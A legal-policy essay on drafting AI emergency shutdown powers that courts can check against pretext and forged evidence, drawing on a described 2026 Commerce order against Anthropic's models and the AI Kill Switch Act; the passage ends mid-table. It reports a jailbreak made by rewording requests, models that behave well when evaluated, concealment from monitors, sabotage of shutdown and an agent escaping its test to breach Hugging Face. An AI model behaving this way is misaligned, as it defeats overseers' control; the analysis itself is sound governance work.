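# Designing AI emergency powers that resist pretext and fabricated evidence

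## What AI emergency powers are and how the evidence for using them can be false

An AI emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government restrict, suspend, recall or take over an AI system, its computing or its developer faster than ordinary procedure allows. An emergency order is a command issued under such a power. The law normally sets conditions, called the trigger, that must be met before anyone may give the order. The factual basis is the facts and evidence offered to show that those conditions are met.

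The main argument for such powers is speed. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and describes two ways one could happen. A model could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape its creators' control and acquire resources on its own. Ordinary rulemaking takes months, which is too slow for either. But an official who has to act within hours has only that long to check the evidence, which may be a test log or a transcript that only a handful of people have seen.

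### From throttling to takeover

Much of the vocabulary for these measures comes from work on what companies could do voluntarily. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) provides a graded list of measures for developers that run their models on servers they control. An emergency order would in effect compel a developer to apply a measure from that list.

Throttling is the mildest measure. The developer caps how many prompts a user can submit in an hour, how many users the model can have, or how many applications can run on top of it. The model itself does not change, and the developer can undo the cap by restoring the previous setting. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly prompt limit. Users then build autonomous agents that had kept stalling under the old limit, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company reinstates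 the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. A developer can also remove a feature, such as the model's ability to browse the web, without capping how much people use the model.

Suspending access goes further, because the company stops serving the model to some or all users. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, stay intact on the company's machines, so service can resume the day the order ends, but users may not recover what they lose in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to break applications that customers have built on the model and to send some of those customers to competitors, and they think it could lead to deaths in certain industries. Past shutdowns are a poor guide to these harms because they happened before many people had come to depend on the models. Microsoft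 withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days.

A recall takes the model off the market, sometimes along with older versions, and may keep it off until an independent reviewer approves its return. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a recall is physically a long suspension. But if the developer must also delete the weights or destroy the hardware that holds them, a court that later finds the evidence false cannot restore the model unless a copy survives.

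Recalling a model achieves much less if it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The risks of such a release spread internationally and irreversibly, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. O'Brien and colleagues call their own restrictions "largely unenforceable" for these models. A government can order the developer and the big download sites to take the files down, but nobody can recall the copies on private machines. An order just before release may therefore be the last one that could work, which gives officials a respectable reason to act early on thin evidence.

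Shutting down computing means cutting power to the machines, whatever is running on them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard this as relatively straightforward while an AI system stays inside data centres. The power can be restored afterwards, though other customers of the same machines will have lost service too. A system that has copied itself on to personal computers is much harder to shut down. Officials would first have to find the machines, for example by tracing network addresses, and Barnett and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone could shut all of them down. The approaches they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, damage that lifting the order would not repair.

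The most drastic step is to take over a laboratory. Government appointees assume control of the building, the staff, the computing accounts and the model weights. A well-known US precedent from another industry is President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, which the Supreme Court struck down. The government can give the laboratory back, but its people will still know what they learned inside, and researchers who resigned may not return. Unlike a suspension, which only deprives people of a model, a takeover lets the government that declared the emergency use the model, which gives it a stronger motive to declare a false emergency.

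### The powers the US government already has

Congress wrote none of the existing US powers for AI emergencies. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or data go abroad, and an "is informed" letter imposes that requirement on a single company at once. The department probably used such a letter in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, make firms accept contracts, and allocate materials and services. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) notes that its drafters had steel mills and tank factories in mind. In October 2026 the administration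 turned to it to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions with a foreign element after declaring a national emergency, provided the threat comes at least substantially from abroad. Procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, according to the statutory text quoted in *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

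Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed these and other statutes, though not the procurement exclusion, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They judged it unlikely that the president would use a 1934 provision that might allow computers to be seized or shut down in a national emergency. Their short answer was that existing law could not support a full licensing regime. The triggers in these statutes concern exports, foreign threats, defence production and sabotage. Hardly any depend on what a model can do, so a judge reviewing an emergency order may have no legal condition against which to test a claim that a model is dangerous. Several proposals of 2026, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would create a power specifically for blocking a model.

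### Four ways the evidence can fail

Suppose a ministry orders Northlake, a fictional developer, to suspend its newest model because the model can break into the control systems of water plants.

The ministry may have made an honest error. Its testers tried the model on a simulated plant and reported that it got in, not noticing that the test instructions still contained the administrator's password. Honest testers can also underestimate a model's danger. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might detect that it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends.

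The minister may instead have exaggerated what the model can do. Suppose the model broke in once in 200 attempts, with an expert correcting its mistakes, and the minister announced that it could break into any water plant in the country.

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason. In this version, the model does reliably break in, and the testers have measured this properly. Three competitors' models do the same, but the ministry leaves them alone. The minister wants to punish Northlake because its founder paid for an opponent's election campaign.

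Fabricated evidence is material that somebody has invented, altered, staged or selectively suppressed to make the trigger conditions appear met or unmet. For example, a contractor working for a competitor might edit a test transcript so that commands typed by a human look like the model's own. The minister reads the transcript, consults advisers who have read the same one, and signs the order in good faith.

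| Failure | Are the stated facts true? | Is the official sincere? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Yes | People independent of the ministry repeat the test |
| Exaggeration | In part | No | The full results, set against a trigger with a measurable threshold |
| Pretext | Possibly all of them | No | Papers from before the order, and the treatment of similar models |
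| Fabrication | No | Possibly | The original files, with a history of who held them |

A safeguard against one failure can be useless against another. In the pretext case, independent testers who repeat the experiment will confirm all the ministry's evidence. Investigators who read the minister's correspondence in the fabrication case will find that the minister believed the transcript. The consequences should also differ. An order based on an honest error should end, but punishing the official as well will make officials hesitate in a real emergency. The failures can also combine, as when a competitor passes a forged transcript to a minister with a grudge, who deliberately avoids examining it closely.

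Several groups have reasons to supply false evidence. Officials may want to justify something they have already decided to do. Companies stand to gain customers when a competitor's model goes offline. A foreign state could stage an attack and leave traces that point to a leading American model, hoping the US government would shut the model down.

The developer has the opposite motive, to hide a real danger, and it usually holds the logs, but missing evidence does not prove concealment. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may at least partly explain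 this.

### What a court does with an emergency order

Judicial review is the procedure by which a court decides whether an official acted lawfully. Rozenshtein notes that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would probably comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, a short freeze on the government's action that courts can sometimes grant within days. The judge would then decide whether the law gave the official this power, whether the trigger conditions existed, and whether the official followed the required steps, but not whether suspending the model was wise. A statute can give similar work to a legislature or an independent panel. Any institution that can examine an order and end it is called a reviewing body.

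The judge works largely from the record, the documents and data that the decision-maker had when deciding. In American cases against government agencies, the court normally considers only that record and disregards reasons that lawyers thought of afterwards. This helps against pretext, at least where officials wrote down what they were doing, but much less against forgery, because a doctored transcript looks like any other document in the file.

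Deference means accepting an official's judgement instead of forming one's own. It comes in degrees, and judges tend to defer heavily in national-security cases, where the government has intelligence and specialist staff that a court lacks. A deferential judge might ask only whether a reasonable minister could have believed that Northlake's model was dangerous, while a judge who shows no deference would ask whether the model was in fact dangerous.

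The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose two competent laboratories test Northlake's model and reach opposite results. If the ministry carries the burden, the suspension ends. If Northlake carries it, as the challenger usually does in an American court, the suspension continues even though nobody has shown that the model can do what the ministry alleges. The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how likely the alleged facts must be. A law might require only reasonable grounds for believing them, or require that they be more likely true than not.

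### Tsai's "manufactured emergency"

The legal scholar Robert Tsai (2020), in *Manufactured Emergencies*, defines a manufactured emergency as a policy problem whose nature or scope officials have invented or have "exaggerated beyond reasonable parameters". He excludes cases where an official judges a danger in good faith but turns out to be wrong, which he considers an excusable mistake. His leading example is the national emergency that President Trump declared at the southern border in 2019, hours after Congress passed a spending measure without the money he wanted for a wall.

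Tsai argues that courts should defer to the executive only conditionally. He identifies three traditional reasons for deference: respect for a coequal branch of government, the soundness of the executive's factual judgements, and its access to experts. The second reason fails when officials show utter disregard for the truth, and the third fails when they deliberately bypass their own experts. In either case, he argues, the court should stop deferring on that measure. The challenger would first produce facts suggesting that the stated reason is contrived or that officials skipped normal procedure, and government lawyers could then try to rebut them. Tsai applies this to the first version of Trump's travel ban, which a small group of aides drafted without the usual consultation with the State Department and Homeland Security. He considers that irregularity enough to deny deference. The Supreme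 Court, reviewing a later version, accepted the national-security rationale by five votes to four.

Tsai also wants judges to examine, at least minimally, the facts on which an emergency depends. He argues that they can do this because they already decide whether the police faced a genuine urgency when they searched without a warrant. He also cites the 2019 case in which the Supreme Court found the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census to be a pretext, though he admits that the case involved neither national security nor a claim of emergency power. To keep judges from overreaching, he ties the inquiry to conditions set by the statute. He concedes that where Congress has set none, a president can hardly be punished for reading the power broadly.

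Much of this carries over to AI, and it would help most where a minister has exaggerated or acted on a pretext. But the challenger must first discredit the evidence, which is difficult for a developer that has received a bare order and may have seen none of it. Fabrication is an even harder problem. The minister who signed because of the forged transcript told the truth as far as he knew it and consulted his advisers, so the court would still defer to him, and if it took a minimal look at the facts, it would find only the transcript.

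## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a bare order of this kind on Friday 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told it to cut off access to its two newest models for every foreign national in the world. The company switched both models off for everyone within five hours. Claude Fable 5, the one open to the public, returned on 1 July. The two sides reached a settlement but never publicly agreed on how serious the danger had been.

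### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's classifiers mattered a great deal. Security researchers call a technique for bypassing such safeguards a jailbreak.

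According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the launch. But Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic had also told officials that it was extending access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

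Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable that week and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models. Amazon has not confirmed this. It told Herrera and Nolan that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

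Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. A shutdown would hurt Amazon financially, so it is unlikely to have invented the report. Its researchers could still have misjudged the severity, however, and according to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, it remained unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable's safeguards at all.

On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had not heard of any such concern before, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according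 to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the News Times.

Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not require the company to cut off Americans. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can be treated as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export, even if both parties are in California. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline worldwide.

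### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the weekend calling officials, and the company's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix, so Fable would have stayed off indefinitely if officials had held to that condition.

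Anthropic eventually met a narrower condition. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also rejects more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), roughly 100 vetted US institutions. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that this proves the government had narrower options than a global shutdown from the start. The government could not have vetted 100 institutions in one evening, but officials had already approved a list of Mythos users.

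Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his letter, he listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

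### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The main source for the administration's side is David Sacks's 13 June post on X, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

| Point in dispute | Sacks | Anthropic | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | The hacking capabilities of Mythos | A few minor software flaws, all previously known | A written report by Amazon, which Anthropic has read |
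| How serious it was | Serious by definition, because it makes a cyberweapon usable | Not serious, because other public models can do the same | Anthropic's own tests of other models |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | No mention of a refusal in either public statement | Conversations on 12 June |
| How officials presented their evidence | A trusted partner of both sides came forward | Officials gave only "verbal evidence" | Conversations, and a letter without details |

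Sacks, an adviser, presented his account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. Lutnick, who signed the order, cited a different danger in his letter: that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. An unnamed source gave the news site Semafor another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. These reasons could all be true, but each would need different evidence.

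Officials had not given Anthropic the factual basis for the order in writing, so it examined the report that it believed lay behind the order. It later announced that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. On 30 June it also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Every model that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, they badly weaken the case for singling out Fable, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while its flagship product was off the market.

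Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She found that Fable refused to review code for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. She argued that defenders need this help and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris's review did little to settle the dispute, because Anthropic had chosen her and the administration, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

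The government may have had better evidence than it showed. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but a reviewing body would want to read the centre's assessment and check its date.

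### The case for acting within a day

Officials had good reason to hurry even if Sacks had some details wrong. A company with strong financial reasons to protect Anthropic had told them about a hole in a public model's safeguards. The model behind those safeguards was, by Anthropic's own account, better than any other at exploiting software flaws. If the hole had proved wide, attackers could have used it while the department drafted a rule, and switching Fable off later would not have repaired the systems they had broken into. A public notice might also have helped attackers find the hole. A mistaken suspension is easier to reverse, although Maldonado notes that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it was suspended.

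This argument justifies a short letter on 12 June, but it does less to explain why, on 30 June, after more than two weeks of technical meetings, the public still had no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

### The "is informed" letter

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, confirming that it was an "is informed" letter. Under the regulation he cited, BIS may tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for particular exports, because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The department does not consult the public first and normally keeps the letter private. Kessler testified that, unlike an export licence, such a letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

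The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Lutnick also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

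It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the deemed-export rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code, while a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can extract much of the technology by training their own models on those answers. Rozenshtein suggests that the department could also argue that dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

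### How far the statute shuts out the courts

Ordinarily a company can challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge ask whether the agency had evidence for the decision and reasoned sensibly from it. Congress removed that option for export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), with two exceptions, functions under the 2018 Act "shall not be subject to" the Procedure Act's rules on judicial review (5 U.S.C. §§ 701 to 706) or its requirements for public rulemaking and formal hearings.

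Challengers are left with *ultra vires* review, in which a court asks only whether an official plainly exceeded the powers that Congress granted. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little this offers them. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a spinning mill in Xinjiang, accusing it of using forced labour, which the company denied. The judges refused to block the restriction. They held that a challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and that routine legal errors or "challenged findings of fact" are not enough. On national security, the court also gives the government's reading of the statute extra deference. The judges doubted that a breach of the department's own regulations could ever be enough, and the "unacceptable risk" condition for an "is informed" letter comes from a regulation.

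A court following *Changji Esquel* would have had almost no room to review the jailbreak evidence in the Fable case. If somebody had forged the Amazon report, the court could have treated the forgery as a dispute over facts and left the order standing. Anthropic's better argument would have been that access is not an export, which a judge could accept or reject without looking at test results. Constitutional claims are another possible basis for a challenge, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the letter's legal ground "very shaky", has raised the First Amendment. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

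### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that seemed to be the proper channel for such problems. It gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find and validate software vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Neither deadline had passed by 12 June.

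These arrangements would not have resolved the dispute even if they had been fully operational. The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in a model's safeguards. Trump's order does not define a severe vulnerability or grant a power to recall a model. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but it leaves existing powers such as export controls intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

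Anthropic has since proposed a way to measure the severity of jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's own test results, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

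### What a judge would have lacked

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Several of them concern evidence that a judge with ordinary powers of review would also have needed:

- A written finding that connected the facts to the trigger. Lutnick asserted a risk involving foreign military intelligence, but he did not explain how a jailbreak that found software flaws created it.
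- The test itself, meaning Amazon's report with the prompts, the code, the model's answers and the number of attempts, together with any evaluation by the government. Anthropic, Moussouris and Sacks had each described the jailbreak in public, and their descriptions conflicted.
- A comparison with other public models by someone with no stake in the result. Anthropic had made its own, and the House members were still asking whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.
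- A restart condition. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and wrote that the requirement would last until further notice. Sacks said that patching the jailbreak would be enough, while press accounts had officials demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass.

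## Writing a trigger that a court can check

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic depended on an "unacceptable risk", and no test result can prove or disprove that a risk is unacceptable. A legislature that writes a new power can give judges more to work with, and much depends on how the trigger begins. Compare two versions of the power that the fictional ministry used against Northlake:

- The minister may suspend a model if the model has broken into the control system of a working water plant.
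- The minister may suspend a model if the minister is satisfied that the model has broken into the control system of a working water plant.

Lawyers call the first wording objective and the second subjective. Under the objective wording, a court can ask whether the break-in happened, but under the subjective wording it may be able to ask only whether the minister honestly thought so. If a forged transcript fooled the minister, an order made under the objective wording was unlawful from the start, while one made under the subjective wording may remain lawful even after the forger confesses.

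Many statutes use a form in between, such as "reasonable grounds to believe". A judge then asks whether a sensible person with the same material would have reached the same belief. This test catches the minister who exaggerated one success in 200 attempts. It protects much less against forgery, because a sensible person could believe a convincing forgery.

There is a decent case for subjective wording, because emergency triggers often concern the future and a court cannot establish as a fact that a model would have caused a disaster next month. Objective wording also makes lawfulness depend on hindsight, so a careful minister who acts on evidence that later proves wrong has exceeded the power. But most forecasts about a model depend on something that has already happened, such as a test result, an intrusion or a theft of weights, and a court can establish whether it happened. A drafter can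 describe the past event objectively and leave officials some latitude over what is likely to follow.

### Liversidge v Anderson

Frightened courts do not always enforce objective wording. In 1940 the British Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the detention without trial of a businessman, Robert Liversidge. The wartime rule, Regulation 18B, allowed this where the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations and that it was necessary to control him. The government had adopted this wording after MPs protested against an earlier version that used the words "if satisfied".

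Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for the grounds for his detention. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942) the House of Lords refused, by four votes to one, to make Anderson give them. The majority read the new words almost as if they were the old ones, so the Home Secretary needed only to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause. They reasoned that he would often act on secret information he could not reveal in court, and that he answered to Parliament.

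Lord Atkin dissented, accusing his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". He pointed out that "if a man has a broken ankle" does not mean "if he thinks he has a broken ankle". The government had used plainly subjective phrases elsewhere in the same regulations, so it knew how to write them.

Later judges agreed with Atkin. In 1951 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, held that similar words in a Ceylon trading regulation required reasonable grounds to exist in fact. In a 1979 tax case, *Rossminster*, Lord Diplock said that the *Liversidge* majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". English judges have also become less willing to read "if satisfied" as making a minister's view conclusive. In the *Tameside* schools case of 1976, the House of Lords held that where a minister's judgement depends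 on certain facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist. In England, a subjective trigger therefore protects a decision from review less than its wording suggests, at least outside national security.

In the United States, a single verb can still make a large difference to how far a court will review a decision. *Webster v Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court noted that Congress had not written simply "when it is necessary". It ruled out ordinary review of the dismissal but allowed the employee's constitutional claims to go ahead.

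Liversidge lost even though the wording favored him, so a drafter who wants judges to examine the facts should also tell them to. One added sentence would be enough: "The court shall decide for itself whether the event occurred."

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill would require large developers to keep a working way to shut down their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

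The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a new model is exempt until the year after it earns $500 million. Fable 5, released in June 2026, earned nothing in 2025, so it would be exempt for the rest of 2026. A court might read the phrase as covering all of a company's large models, but Congress could easily remove the doubt. CISA must update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year, so the agency behind the orders also helps decide who can receive one.

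The trigger is that a "covered incident" has occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
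- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to its own weights.

The provision on deaths and damage is the easiest for a court to check. Coroners can count the dead, accountants can estimate the losses, and engineers can testify about what caused both. The drawback is that the government cannot act under this provision until ten people have died.

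The other three have no threshold of harm. Because the examples of lost control do not limit the definition, an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong folder while pursuing a goal nobody gave it might qualify. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case, but a judge would still have to set the threshold that Congress left out. Concealment of an intention would also be hard to prove. Engineers can show that a model hid a file, but a court would also have to decide whether the model had an intention, and experts disagree about how to establish that.

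The sabotage provision also doesn't require the model to be responsible. If a foreign hacker or a rival's agent blocks a shutdown instruction, the condition is met even though the model did nothing wrong. This gap is serious because people might try to trigger the power on purpose, and jamming an instruction is much easier than making a model misbehave.

The Secretary may act on determining "that a covered incident has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Whether an incident occurred is an objective question, but the word "determines" encourages judges to ask whether the Secretary had adequate support for the conclusion, which is an easier test for the government to meet than whether the conclusion was right. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the Secretary has not ruled within five days, the request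 counts as refused, so a company can lose at this stage without being given a reason.

The company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no standard of review. A court would probably apply the ordinary test for agency decisions, because the bill, unlike export-control law, does not exclude the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic would have been much better off under these rules than under the law that applied to it in June. But the D.C. Circuit is an appeals court, which normally hears no witnesses, so the company could not question anyone there about a forged transcript.

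The Secretary must also report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company affected. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to include the evidence. Regulation 18B also required the Home Secretary to report regularly to Parliament on detentions, but this did not help Liversidge learn why he was imprisoned.

Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

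### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

The bill followed an incident that its trigger may not cover. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent ran on a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation in which it prompted models to carry out advanced hacking to measure their ability. The agent escaped the test environment before attacking Hugging Face.

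Suppose the Secretary had ordered OpenAI to shut the models down the next day. OpenAI would meet the revenue test if the court counted all its models together. No deaths or damage of $100 million came to light, so the Secretary would have to rely on loss of control. OpenAI could reply that it had told the agent to hack, and that the agent pursued the intended goal against the wrong target. I suspect most judges would side with the Secretary, because nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face.

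The exclusion for testing is harder to get round. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that the agent has escaped is no longer controlled. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and an internal evaluation easily fits that phrase. The breach began inside a test and ended outside it, so whether the exclusion applies depends on which moment counts. Broadband Breakfast points out another obstacle, which is that the bill concerns systems a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. A court could decide either way, but OpenAI would have the easier case.

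The Fable jailbreak would not qualify either. It caused no deaths and no known damage, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both incidents. In it, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says the government could act "when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the tools that developers must maintain. The government can give an order only after an incident has occurred.

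Excluding tests makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a ministry could otherwise manufacture an incident in its own laboratory. A narrower exclusion would keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face breach: "A covered incident does not include conduct whose effects stayed within systems that the tester owned or had permission to use."

### How the other proposals compare

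The main rival in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by 11 MPs, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as TechRound reported. Articles 90 and 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, deal with dangerous general-purpose models.

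| Measure | Trigger | Who decides that it is met | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | D.C. Circuit, with no stated standard | In a House committee |
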